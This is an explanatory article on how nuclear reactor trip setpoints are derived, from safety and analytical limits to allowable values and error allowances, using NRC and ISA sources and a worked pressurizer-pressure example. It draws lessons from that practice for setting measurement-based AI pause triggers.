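# Nuclear reactor trip setpoints, from analytical limits to allowable values, and what an AI trigger would need in their place

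## What a reactor trip is and how its setpoint is built up

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. Radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off some heat, which pumps must carry away. Operators can trip a reactor by hand, and a reactor protection system trips it automatically when a measured quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water, reaches a fixed value called the trip setpoint.

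No instrument measures exactly. If technicians set the trip right at the value required by the plant's safety analysis, and the errors fell evenly on both sides, the real trip would come too late about half the time. Engineers therefore put the setpoint on the cautious side of that value, far enough from it to cover the errors they expect, and technicians test the equipment at intervals to check that the margin is still large enough. People who propose AI pause triggers, meaning stated measurement results at which AI development or deployment must pause or change, look to this practice because it ties a measurement to a mandatory stop and sets the allowance for error in advance. AI capability scores are also measurements, but nobody has an agreed account of their errors, so the reactor case shows what an AI trigger would have to supply by other means.

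### From the sensor to the falling rods

A protection channel is the chain of equipment that turns one physical quantity into one yes-or-no signal. In a pressure channel, a sensor responds to the pressure, a transmitter converts the response into an electrical signal, and electronics in a cabinet pass the signal to a comparator, which engineers call a bistable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes a high-pressure channel from end to end in its training manual, *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual Section 12.1 Reactor Protection System*. In that channel, the bistable keeps its output voltage on while the pressure signal is below the setpoint. When the signal reaches the setpoint, the output falls to zero, which cuts the power to one relay in each of two separate logic cabinets, and each relay opens a contact.

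Four channels measure the same pressure, and the logic trips the reactor when two of them signal a trip. When the second channel signals, current stops flowing to the coils that hold the reactor trip breakers closed. The breakers open, the rod drive mechanisms lose power, and the rods fall. The two breakers are in series, so opening either one cuts the power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives the time for full insertion as a handful of seconds.

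The trip system needs electricity to keep the reactor running but not to stop it, so a loss of power, the most likely failure, leaves the system in a safe state. Under the two-out-of-four rule, one broken instrument can neither cause nor prevent a trip. The rule protects much less against an error that all four transmitters share, such as one caused by an inaccurate test gauge, and the allowance in the setpoint has to cover such errors.

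According to the NRC, failure of the protection system accounted for only 6.3 percent of the core damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah. These shares are small because the system almost always works. If it were sure to fail, the risk would be 1,300 times larger at Surry and 450 times larger at Sequoyah, a multiple called the "risk achievement factor".

Technicians can test most of a channel while the reactor runs. They first put the channel's output into the tripped position, so a trip signal from any one of the other three channels would shut down the reactor. Then they feed a test signal into the bistable and vary it slowly until a lamp goes out. The signal's value at that point is the measured setpoint.

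It is not quite the value at which the channel will trip in earnest. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide that never became a final staff position in that form, reserves a separate word, "trippoint", for the true process value at which the channel acts during operation:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error

The setpoint is a fixed number, but the trippoint is a random variable that nobody can know exactly, even at the moment of the test. Accident conditions may move it further by exposing the channel to heat or shaking that is absent during the test. Every step in a setpoint calculation serves to bound the last term of that equation.

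### Span, calibration and two kinds of error

An instrument's span is the difference between the lowest and highest values it can report. A transmitter that covers 1,700 to 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi) has a span of 800 psi. Engineers often state errors as a percentage of span because the same percentage can then apply to instruments with different spans. For this transmitter, an error of 1 percent of span is 8 psi.

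To calibrate a transmitter, a technician applies a known pressure, reads the electrical output with a digital meter, and adjusts the transmitter until the two agree. In *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, a report for the Beaver Valley 2 plant in Pennsylvania, Reagan, Tuley and colleagues (2000) reason that the accuracy of the test equipment limits what a technician can learn about the transmitter, so the test equipment error and the transmitter's calibration error should be treated together. They also note that technicians calibrate sensors at ordinary room pressure and temperature during a shutdown. The effects of operating heat and pressure therefore need separate allowances.

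If a technician applied exactly 2,385 psi to the same transmitter a hundred times, the readings would scatter a little. This scatter is due to random error, the part of the error that varies unpredictably around zero. The usual measure of its size is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 68 readings in a hundred lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 within two. With a standard deviation of 4 psi, about 95 readings would fall within 8 psi of the average.

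The average itself may be off. If it came out at 2,382 psi, the transmitter would have a low bias of 3 psi. Bias is error that pushes readings in one direction, and taking more readings does not remove it. For a trip on rising pressure, a channel that reads 3 psi low reaches its setpoint of 2,385 only when the true pressure is 2,388, so the trip comes late. A channel that reads high trips early, which loses the owner some electricity but does not endanger the core.

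Engineers treat random errors and biases separately because independent random errors partly cancel one another and biases don't. The rule for combining random errors allows for this, so applying it to errors that all go in one direction produces a margin that is too small. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* (1989) warned plant owners against this mistake. Reagan and colleagues use an equation with sixteen terms, including the sensor's accuracy, its drift (change over time that the process did not cause), temperature effects, and the test equipment. They combine fourteen of the terms in the random part, then add the other two, an allowance for harsh accident environments and a bias term, directly to it.

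### The worked example and the order of its limits

All the calculations use the same example, a high-pressure trip in a pressurized water reactor, where water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling in bulk. A vessel called the pressurizer holds steam above water and regulates the pressure of the whole cooling circuit. Pressures are in psig, pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

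The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual Section 10.2 Pressurizer Pressure Control System* gives the normal pressure as 2,235 psig. If pressure rises to 2,260 psig, valves begin to spray cooler water into the steam, which condenses some of it and lowers the pressure. These valves are fully open by 2,310 psig, and relief valves start to vent steam at 2,335 psig. If the pressure still reaches 2,385 psig, the reactor trips.

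The example takes its normal pressure and trip setpoint from the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*. Its span of 800 psi is the manual's range for the operator's pressure control knob, which the example applies to the transmitters. The safety limit of 2,735 psig corresponds to the manual's requirement that the safety valves keep the system below 2,750 psi absolute, which is the design pressure plus 10 percent. (Absolute pressure includes atmospheric pressure, so it is about 15 psi higher.) The analytical limit of 2,410 psig is an assumption of the example, and all the error figures are invented for teaching.

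For a variable that is dangerous when it rises, the limits stand in this order, from the lowest pressure to the highest:

- **Normal operation:** the control system holds the pressure near 2,235 psig.
- **Nominal trip setpoint:** this is the value to which technicians actually set the channel, here 2,385 psig.
- **Limiting trip setpoint:** this is the least cautious setting allowed, equal to the analytical limit less the total loop uncertainty, the combined allowance for all the channel's errors.
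- **Allowable value:** this is the least cautious setting at which technicians may find the channel in a test and still count it as operable.
- **Analytical limit:** this is the pressure at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action starts, here 2,410 psig.
- **Safety limit:** this is the limit on pressure that protects the barriers holding in radioactivity, here 2,735 psig.

The three gaps differ greatly in size. The nominal setpoint is 150 psi above normal pressure, which gives the spray and relief valves room to work and keeps small disturbances from shutting the plant down. The safety limit is 325 psi above the analytical limit, because pressure keeps rising while the signal travels and the rods fall. The gap between the nominal setpoint and the analytical limit is 25 psi, or 3.1 percent of span, and measurement errors have to fit within it. It is the only gap that depends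 on knowing how wrong the instrument might be.

The transmitters in the example read only up to 2,500 psig, 235 psi below the safety limit, so the channel could never show that the plant had passed that limit. The channel only needs to be accurate near 2,385 psig, because the safety analysis shows that a trip there keeps the pressure from exceeding the limit.

The allowable value's place in the list is less settled than that of the other items. The NRC observed in its 2014 draft that where the value falls depends on the method of calculation, which the agency and the industry argued over for years. The diagram in the current standard no longer shows how the allowable value relates to the nominal setpoint. Terms also vary: Westinghouse uses "safety analysis limit" for the analytical limit and "channel statistical allowance" for the total loop uncertainty, and the NRC conceded in its draft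 that no terminology was universally accepted.

### Who writes the rules, and how they came about

The NRC writes the regulations, which require settings that trigger automatic protective action before a safety limit is exceeded. It also publishes regulatory guides that describe ways of complying, but a plant owner may choose another way and defend it. A committee of specialists at the International Society of Automation (ISA, originally the Instrument Society of America) writes the technical standard. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, represents plant owners in dealings with the NRC. Vendors such as Westinghouse supply protection equipment and often the setpoint calculations, as in the Beaver Valley report.

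By the mid-1970s setpoint drift was a recognised problem. The NRC published the first edition of its guide, *Instrument spans and setpoints*, in November 1975 and a revision a year later. ISA also formed its subcommittee on setpoint drift in 1975. Plant owners had to report each setpoint that had moved past its limit, and the NRC received so many reports that it opened a generic safety issue, a file on a problem common to many plants. The NRC's record of that issue, *Setpoint Drift in Instrumentation*, draws on a review of event reports from 1976 to 1978. The NRC acknowledged that the strict reporting rule accounted for some of the reports.

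Much of the trouble came from too little margin rather than from drift. The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) attributes most of these violations to setpoints that didn't allow enough for instrument accuracy, the expected environment and small variations in calibration. Some plants had set the channel equal to the limit in their technical specifications, the operating rules attached to a plant's licence. With no margin, even an instrument that is working properly will eventually be found past the limit, and the owner then has to report it.

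ISA issued the first edition of its standard in 1982, with NRC staff taking part. The NRC endorsed it in February 1986 and closed the generic issue that year without new requirements. In December 1999 the agency endorsed the 1994 edition, with clarifications and limitations, but it never endorsed the 2000 edition. The 2014 draft guide would have added many of the agency's own conditions to the 2006 edition. It drew objections and questions, including some from members of ISA's setpoint subcommittee, and the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1411* runs to 124 pages.

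The current edition, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018, dates from December 2018, and ISA reaffirmed it in 2025 (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which approves US standards). It addresses several of the agency's concerns, including how much confidence an error estimate must carry. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses it in a single sentence with no exceptions, a marked change from the 2014 draft. The guide also explains why plants still needed one. When owners set up formal programs to calculate setpoints, they found that the values in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations, partly because staff had misunderstood how a setting found in a test relates to the allowable value.

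## Safety limits and limiting safety system settings

In the worked example, the settings below the pressure limit of 2,735 psig keep the plant from reaching that limit. Section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1968, defines both safety limits and limiting safety system settings and attaches duties to each. The current text is online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under the title *Technical specifications*.

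### The definitions and the duties

A safety limit is a limit on an important process variable, such as pressure or temperature, that is necessary to "reasonably protect the integrity of certain physical barriers" against a release of radioactivity. A pressurized water reactor has three such barriers: the metal tubes, called cladding, that enclose the fuel; the steel vessel and its piping, which hold the cooling water; and the containment building that surrounds both.

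A limiting safety system setting is a setting for an automatic protective device related to a variable with a significant safety function. If the variable also has a safety limit, the owner must choose the setting so that automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds the limit. The regulations do not define "settings", as the NRC noted in its 2014 draft. By then, the agency and the industry had already disputed whether the trip setpoint or the allowable value is the legal setting.

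If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the owner must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review what happened, and record the cause and the reasons for the remedy. The owner may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. These requirements apply even if the excursion was brief or did no visible damage.

The duty is looser when the owner finds that the automatic safety system does not work as required. The owner must take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown. The duties to notify, review and record are the same, but this paragraph of the rule does not require the NRC's permission to restart. The difference is reasonable because a faulty channel reduces the plant's protection while other channels still work, but a plant that has exceeded a safety limit may already have a damaged barrier.

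The same section of the eCFR also covers plants that reprocess used fuel, with more flexible rules. Their protective action may be manual, and the owner may keep a process running after it exceeds a safety limit if stopping it would be less safe. Reactors must have automatic protective action and must shut down unconditionally if they exceed a safety limit.

The numbers come from the owner's safety analysis. In an NRC example, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig, which becomes the limit in the technical specifications if the agency approves it. The owner must also submit a summary of the reasons, known as the bases, which does not become part of the specifications. The owner must comply with the limit, and anyone who wants to challenge or change it can consult the bases.

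### What the limits protect

A plant has very few safety limits. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) gives the bases for a model set of specifications that owners adapt to their own reactors. It has only two entries for safety limits, one for the reactor core and one for coolant pressure. The core entry protects the cladding by preventing both a loss of cooling at its surface and melting of the fuel inside. Dozens of other items, including the pressure in the containment building, appear only as limiting conditions for operation. When a plant does not meet one of these conditions, the owner can follow a prescribed remedy, often with a deadline, instead of shutting down at once.

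In nucleate boiling, small steam bubbles can form on a fuel rod's hot cladding and carry heat away as they break off, even though the surrounding water does not boil in bulk. This cools the cladding so well that it stays only slightly hotter than the boiling point of the water. If the rod gives off too much heat for the conditions around it, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, a change called **departure from nucleate boiling** (DNB). Heat passes poorly through steam, so the cladding temperature climbs steeply. Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, then reacts with water to form a weaker oxide, and the tube may break and release radioactive material into the coolant.

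The heat flux (heat per unit of surface) at which DNB begins depends on pressure, flow, temperature and the shape of the fuel assembly. Theory alone does not predict it well enough, so engineers measure it on bundles of electrically heated rods and fit a formula, called a correlation, to the results. They then calculate a ratio for each place in the core:

DNB ratio = heat flux at which the correlation predicts DNB ÷ actual heat flux

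The limit on the ratio has to be higher than 1 because test results scatter around the correlation. If some test bundles had reached DNB at only 85 percent of the predicted heat flux, the ratio would have to stay above 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, to cover them. The NRC requires at least 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest rod does not reach DNB, which leaves a small chance that a steam film forms on that rod.

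**Fuel centreline temperature.** The fuel is made of ceramic uranium dioxide pellets, which melt at roughly 2,800 °C. Heat flows outward from the middle of a pellet to the water, so the centreline is hottest. If the local power per unit length of rod is too high, the centre melts and expands, and the pellet may press on the cladding until the cladding fails. Laboratory measurements give the melting point, and a calculation of heat flow in the rod converts it into a maximum power per unit length.

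One version of the fuel melting criterion in the NRC's bases says that the hottest pellet "must not experience centerline fuel melting". Another requires a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the pellet does not melt, which is the same standard that applies to departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). Only the second version can be checked against uncertain data, because a calculation with errors in it cannot guarantee that melting will never happen.

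The safety limit on coolant pressure is meant to keep the reactor vessel and pipes from bursting, since they are the next barrier if the cladding fails. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) allows the pressure in a reactor vessel to rise to 110 percent of its design value during a disturbance, and an older engineering code for piping and valves allows 120 percent. The safety limit uses the stricter of the two. For a design pressure of 2,500 psi absolute, that is 2,750 psi absolute, or the 2,735 psig in the worked example.

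Before the first fuel goes in, the ASME code also requires a test in which the system holds water at 125 percent of design pressure, or about 3,125 psi. A new plant has therefore withstood pressure well above its safety limit, but the NRC still warns that exceeding the limit may cause immediate failure. If the plant was running or starting up, the NRC gives operators one hour to bring the pressure back within the limit and shut the reactor down. If it was already shut down, they have five minutes to lower the pressure, because the vessel may be cooler and its steel less able to stretch without cracking. In that case the specifications do not require them to cool the plant further, since rapid cooling would add thermal stress to the stress from pressure.

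Several devices, including the high-pressure trip and the safety valves on the pressurizer and the steam lines, together keep pressure below the limit. The spray and relief valves normally act before the trip, but they do not count towards this protection because the safety analysis assumes that none of them operates.

### Limits that no sensor can read

The worked example is unusual because its trip and safety limit are both set on coolant pressure, which a transmitter can measure. In a comment printed in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), an anonymous writer said that safety limits are often calculated because sensors cannot measure them directly, and that the quantity that starts a trip generally differs from the one that has the limit. The commenter wanted the NRC to explain this because the diagram in the ISA standard shows the analytical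 limit and the safety limit side by side and could mislead readers. The NRC declined to change its guide, replying that the diagram was only an illustration and that both limits come from a safety analysis outside the standard's scope. It did not dispute the commenter's description.

The core limits show how a plant can enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. No instrument measures the DNB ratio or the temperature at the centre of every fuel pellet. Engineers calculate in advance which combinations of reactor power, coolant pressure and average coolant temperature would bring the core to a limit, and draw these as boundary lines on a chart. All three quantities can be obtained from instruments outside the fuel. The DNB ratio also depends on the coolant flow and on how the power divides between the top and bottom halves of the core, so the trip settings have to allow for those as well.

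Two of the trips use the temperature difference between the water entering and leaving the core. The water heats up more when the core produces more power, so the difference is a measure of power. The overtemperature trip protects mainly against DNB, and the overpower trip mainly against too much heat in the fuel.

This method fails if the water leaving the core starts to boil, because boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter and the temperature difference no longer rises with power. The core limits therefore require that the water in the outlet pipe hold, on average, no more heat than liquid water can hold at its boiling point. Another condition keeps the share of steam at the core exit within the range for which the DNB correlation is valid. Both conditions mark the range in which the measurements and the correlation can be trusted, rather than a point at which fuel breaks. The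 other limits are valid only if the plant stays inside that range.

### A trip with no safety limit on its own variable

The legal definition is harder to apply to the low-flow trip. If the coolant pumps lose power, flow through the core falls and the rods can approach DNB within seconds, so the protection system trips the reactor on low flow. Flow clearly has a significant safety function, which makes the setting a limiting safety system setting. But the model specifications place no safety limit on flow itself. The rule's requirement to act before the plant exceeds a safety limit applies only to variables that have such a limit, and the NRC's glossary entry, *Limiting safety system settings*, keeps this condition. On a literal reading, the owner would have to specify a low-flow setting, but this requirement would not determine its value.

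General Design Criterion 20, in Appendix A to the same part of the regulations, closes much of this gap. Appendix A sets minimum design requirements for water-cooled reactors. As the NRC quotes it, the criterion requires the protection system to act automatically to keep the fuel within its "specified acceptable fuel design limits" during anticipated operational occurrences, which are disturbances that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life. The criterion also requires the system to sense accident conditions and start the equipment that deals with them.

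The first clause ties the low-flow trip to the DNB limit, regardless of what the trip measures. The second clause covers signals such as high pressure in the containment building, which can indicate a broken coolant pipe and start emergency cooling. The model specifications contain no safety limit on containment pressure, so an analytical limit from the accident analysis must be used instead.

The trip on low coolant pressure exists because water boils more easily at lower pressure, which brings the fuel closer to DNB. Coolant pressure has its own safety limit of 2,735 psig, but that limit is a maximum, so the low-pressure trip does not protect it. To find the limit that a trip protects, one has to know what damage the trip prevents as well as which variable it measures.

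The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let applicants deviate from the design criteria without a formal exemption. The summary of the proposal's major provisions does not mention section 50.36. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### What makes a safety limit usable

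Owners and regulators both want to keep radioactive material behind its barriers, even when they disagree about cost or margins. Part 53, a newer and optional set of rules for reactor licences, uses a different kind of limit for the same purpose. In Part 53, the eCFR lists limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor system that could cause an excessive release, along with operating limits tied to safety functions.

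A known mechanism connects the harm a trip is meant to prevent to a quantity that instruments can measure. Engineers can set a trip on coolant temperature because they know how heat leaves a fuel rod, when a steam film forms, and how hot steam reacts with zirconium. Without that knowledge, they could measure the temperature precisely and still not know which readings were dangerous.

A safety limit can differ from the exact point of failure. Plants pass a pressure test well above the limit of 110 percent of design pressure, and the DNB criterion allows a small probability of DNB. The limit is useful because the owner and the NRC accepted it in advance, and because exceeding it obliges the owner to shut down the reactor without first proving that anything broke. A developer and a regulator could agree on an AI test score in the same way. But a score, like a coolant temperature, is only a reading.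 To derive the threshold as reactor engineers do, they would also need to know how a given score leads to a given harm.

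## Analytical limits and the accident analyses behind them

Reactor engineers derive a trip threshold from a safety limit by simulating accidents on a computer. In each simulation, such as one of a sudden loss of the turbine, they assume that protective action starts when a measured quantity reaches a chosen value. If the plant stays within every safety limit in every event that relies on the trip, that value can serve as the analytical limit. In the worked example, the analytical limit is 2,410 psig.

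A safety limit describes a condition the plant must avoid. An analytical limit is an assumption in a calculation, and the plant's owner has to set and maintain the instruments so that the assumption is true.

### How analysts find the limit

Plant owners set out these calculations in a safety analysis report. *Accident Analyses* (2018), a chapter of the report for the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina, sorts events into four classes by how often engineers expect them: normal operation, faults of moderate frequency, infrequent faults and limiting faults. The more likely an event is, the less radiological harm it may do. For each event, the analysts then work through much the same steps:

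1. They start the plant at the worst edge of normal operation, for example with the power slightly above its rated value.
2. They assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment, and they leave the most effective control rod stuck above the core.
3. They give no credit to helpful equipment that is not safety grade, meaning equipment that the owner does not build and test to nuclear safety standards.
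4. They choose a trial value for the trip and a delay between the moment the plant reaches that value and the moment the rods start to fall.
5. They run the model and record the most extreme value of every quantity that has a limit, including coolant pressure, the DNB ratio and fuel temperature.
6. If any limit fails, they move the trial value in the cautious direction, or change the equipment, and run the model again.

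The worst assumption depends on the event. A reactor's power responds to changes in the temperature of its fuel and water, and a strong response makes some accidents milder and others more severe. The V. C. Summer analysts therefore use large values for this feedback in some events and small ones in others, and justify each choice. They do not rely on a control system to make an accident milder, but if its normal operation would make the result worse, they assume it runs.

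The starting conditions assumed in an accident analysis also restrict how the owner may run the plant, because the result holds only if the plant is within those conditions when the accident begins. The NRC notes in its model specifications that the operating limits on pressure, temperature and flow, or the initial conditions assumed in the analyses, are stricter than the core safety limits.

### A turbine trip, step by step

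In a pressurized water reactor, hot coolant passes through steam generators, where it boils water in a separate circuit to make steam for the turbine. If the turbine trips or the electrical generator loses its connection to the grid, valves quickly shut off the steam. The reactor is still at full power, so the pressure and temperature in the steam generators rise and less heat can leave the coolant. The coolant gets hotter, expands and surges into the pressurizer, where it compresses the steam there and raises the pressure of the whole coolant circuit.

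*Accident Analyses* classes a loss of electrical load as a fault of moderate frequency. Its table of available equipment lists two automatic trips, on high pressurizer pressure and on overtemperature, along with the manual trip and the safety valves on the pressurizer and steam generators. In the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor, a loss of load without a turbine trip produces no direct trip signal, and the reactor trips only if conditions approach a safety limit, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*.

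The V. C. Summer report has results for the event with and without automatic pressure control, and the two cases test different limits. Pressure is highest without the spray and relief valves, so that case is the harder test for the vessel and pipes. When the valves operate, the pressure stays lower and the coolant boils more easily, which is the harder test for the fuel.

**Initial conditions.** For events where DNB is not the main concern, the V. C. Summer analysts add the largest steady errors to the rated values. They allow 2 percent for core power, 2.1 percent for coolant flow and 50 psi for pressurizer pressure. For average coolant temperature, they allow 4.0 °F upwards and 5.3 °F downwards. The pressure and temperature allowances cover normal variation under automatic control as well as measurement error.

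If the plant in the worked example had the same pressure allowance, an accident could start at any pressure from 2,185 to 2,285 psig. Analysts may have to run both extremes, because it is not obvious which is worse. A high starting pressure is closer to the safety limit, but the reactor trips sooner. If the starting pressure is low, the reactor runs at full power for longer before the trip, and the coolant has more time to heat up.

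*Accident Analyses* defines the trip delay as the time from when the plant reaches the trip condition to when the rods are free to fall. This includes the time for the instruments to respond, the breakers to open and the drive mechanisms to release the rods. At another plant, the table *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* limits the response time of the high-pressure trip to 1.15 seconds.

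The rods then need time to fall. The V. C. Summer analysts allow 2.7 seconds for the first 85 percent of the distance. They also assume that most of the power comes from the lower part of the core, which is seldom the case, so rods entering from the top have little effect early in their fall. They assume the rods have less total effect than the core calculations predict.

**Peak pressure and margin.** The adjustment of the trial value is easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented for teaching, like the error figures in the worked example. Suppose that analysts assume a delay of 2 seconds and try a trip at 2,450 psig. The model gives a peak pressure of 2,740 psig, which is 5 psi above the safety limit, so the trial fails. They try again at 2,410 psig, and the peak falls to 2,705 psig:

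margin to the safety limit = 2,735 − 2,705 = 30 psi

The analytical limit can be 2,410 psig if the fuel limits are also met and the analyses of the other events that rely on this trip show acceptable results.

A trip at about 2,444 psig would have just met the pressure limit. The analysts chose 2,410 psig instead, which leaves some margin for later changes, such as a new fuel design. But a lower analytical limit pushes the trip setpoint down towards normal operation and makes needless shutdowns more likely.

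The safety limit applies wherever the pressure is highest, which is usually near the outlet of the coolant pumps. The transmitters measure the pressure in the pressurizer, where it is lower. So even for this trip, the model has to calculate the highest pressure from the pressurizer reading.

During startup tests, the owner of V. C. Summer demonstrates that the real instrument errors and delays are no larger than the assumed ones.

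### Why the two limits often lie on different variables

One run of the model produces values for every quantity that has a limit, and any of them may determine where the trip must be set. The V. C. Summer table lists the high-pressure trip for both the loss of load and an accident in which control rods withdraw while the reactor is at power, so the trip's analytical limit has to work for both. The overtemperature trip also protects against both events, but it acts on a temperature difference to protect the DNB ratio.

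The V. C. Summer analysts set the limit on the DNB ratio at 1.43 for a coolant channel surrounded by fuel rods and 1.42 for a channel beside a control rod guide tube. They add the trip to a chart of core limits, which plots average coolant temperature against the temperature difference across the core. The chart has a DNB line for each coolant pressure and a line showing where the trip would act if all the instrument and setpoint errors were in the unsafe direction. The core is protected as long as no DNB line crosses into the area enclosed by the trip lines.

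Such a chart shows both limits as lines in degrees. Without it, nobody can subtract one limit from the other, because the analytical limit is a temperature difference and the safety limit has no units. The 2020 comment to the NRC called the ISA diagram misleading because it draws these two different quantities on a single scale.

The diagram can mislead even when both limits are pressures, because a reader might take the whole gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit for spare room. In the worked example, the gap is 325 psi, but the pressure in the invented run above rises 295 psi after it passes the analytical limit, so only 30 psi is spare. In its 2014 draft, the NRC replaced an earlier version of the diagram with one that stops at the analytical limit and omits the safety limit.

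### The dispute over surrogate safety limits

In the same 2014 draft, the NRC went further and proposed treating analytical limits as "surrogate safety limits", subject to the same requirements and guidance as safety limits. It reasoned that the safety analysis shows the plant staying within its safety limits if protective action starts in time, so an owner protects the safety limit by protecting the analytical limit.

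This would have closed the gap that the low-flow trip exposes. Flow has no safety limit, so its analytical limit would have counted as one. Setpoints that protect such a surrogate limit would have had to meet the same criteria as setpoints that protect a safety limit directly.

In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014) objected on behalf of NEI that the proposal could cause confusion about what an owner must do after exceeding a safety limit. For example, technicians might find during a routine test that a setpoint has moved by more than its tolerance. If the analytical limit counted as a safety limit, someone might conclude that the plant had exceeded one, which would require a shutdown and the NRC's permission to restart.

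Plant companies added comments to Hutchins's letter. NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, argued that the two limits are not the same because vendors usually keep a margin between them. It pointed out that analysts base many core limits on the worst moment in the fuel's life, so the true margin is much larger most of the time. DTE, a plant owner, complained that the draft did not define "surrogate safety limit" and asked how the term would apply to a setpoint with no analytical limit.

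NEI and the NRC were partly talking about different things. If technicians find a setpoint at 2,415 psig in a test, the trip might have come late, but the coolant may never have reached that pressure, let alone the safety limit 320 psi higher. The duties that follow an exceeded safety limit would therefore be out of place. The NRC still had a good reason to want strict criteria for choosing the setpoint, because the safety analysis is valid only if the trip acts by the analytical limit. The draft could have demanded those criteria without broadly applying "the same requirements" as for safety limits, and that wording left the draft open to NEI's objection.

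The proposal lapsed when the NRC dropped the 2014 draft and turned to the 2018 ISA standard. In its 2021 replies to comments, the NRC said that ISA's committee had considered the draft's criteria when revising the standard and had addressed those it thought relevant. The new draft guide's positions then replaced the 2014 positions, including the one on surrogate limits.

### Conservative analysis and best-estimate analysis

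The steps above are a conservative analysis, in which analysts give each uncertain input a pessimistic value and run the model. If the result is acceptable, they can expect any milder combination of values to be acceptable too, without needing to know how likely each value is.

A single input can include several pessimistic choices. To estimate the heat from radioactive decay soon after a shutdown, the V. C. Summer analysts compared three published curves, because measurements for short times were sparse. For accidents in which the reactor loses coolant, they used the highest curve and added 20 percent. They added only 10 percent to the heat from neutron capture in uranium, because they had better data for it. With these allowances, the result no longer describes what the plant would probably do.

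*Best Estimate Methods for Safety Analysis and Trip Assessment* (Morreale, 2008), a Canadian student conference paper, sets out the practical objection to using the maximum of each uncertainty. Uncertainties grow as a plant and its instruments age, so the analyst must move the trip setpoint closer to normal operation, which makes needless shutdowns more likely. The owner may then have to run the reactor below full power to restore the distance between its operating level and the setpoint. Morreale also objects that the method makes it impossible to know the exact margin to the safety limit.

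The alternative is best-estimate analysis plus uncertainty. Analysts use the most realistic model they have, describe each uncertain input by a range and a probability distribution, and run the model many times with randomly drawn values. In Morreale's example, a plant loses the water supply to its steam generators. The analyst draws a set of starting conditions, runs the accident repeatedly from that state with different errors in the instruments and the computer model, and then does the same for many other starting states. The results form a distribution of trip times instead of a single worst case. The limit must usually hold with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, and a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed.

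Suppose such an analysis of the invented turbine trip showed, with the required confidence, that the peak pressure would stay below 2,665 psig, rather than the 2,705 psig of the conservative run. The margin to the safety limit would grow from 30 to 70 psi with no change to the plant. The owner could keep the extra margin or ask to raise the analytical limit, which would allow a higher trip setpoint and fewer needless shutdowns. Raising the limit would remove some of the caution that the pessimistic inputs had provided and make safety depend more on the probability distributions being right.

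Regulators have accepted mixtures of the two methods. In July 2000, the NRC approved Siemens Power Corporation's *Statistical Setpoint/Transient Methodology for Combustion Engineering Type Reactors* (2000), which lets analysts either fix each input at its most limiting value or treat it statistically. For the trip that protects against fuel melting, they subtract the power at which the trip acts from the power at which the fuel would melt, accounting for uncertainties. If the result is not positive with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, they make the trip setting stricter and recalculate.

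For whole accidents, Siemens Power Corporation checks DNB, fuel melting and system pressure in the same way. Because the full model takes effort to run, analysts use it to build a "response surface", a simpler formula that reproduces its results near the most sensitive point. In a simplified version of the DNB check, they hold the inputs that drive the accident at pessimistic values and vary only those that enter the DNB ratio. The NRC judged that fixing those inputs makes the check more conservative. It limited its approval to reactors with the protection systems described in the report and required the company to re-evaluate the method before treating more variables statistically.

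The V. C. Summer analysts also mix the methods. For most events in which DNB is the main concern, they start the plant at its normal power, temperature and pressure rather than at worst-case values, because they have already combined the errors in those quantities statistically and included the result in the limit on the DNB ratio.

### Where the same error can count twice

That last choice avoids counting the same error twice. If the analysts raised the DNB limit to cover a temperature error and also started the accident analysis 4 °F too hot, the plant would still be safe, but its trips would be set closer to normal operation than the evidence requires.

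In US practice, two groups share the work of setting the margin between the safety limit and the trip setpoint, so it is easy for both to allow for the same error. Morreale draws this margin as a single stack, with separate layers for the time delay, instrument error, simulation error and uncertainty about the plant's starting condition. Accident analysts handle the part between the safety limit and the analytical limit, and instrument engineers handle the part between the analytical limit and the setpoint.

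If the accident analysis already includes the time a transmitter takes to respond, an instrument engineer who adds a pressure allowance for the same delay counts it twice. In the 2014 draft, the NRC asked engineers to recognize such delays in their error calculations and to describe briefly how the safety analysis had covered them. The 2018 ISA standard, which the NRC quoted in its 2021 replies, is more general. It requires the total loop uncertainty to cover the listed instrument errors "unless they were included in the determination of the analytical limit".

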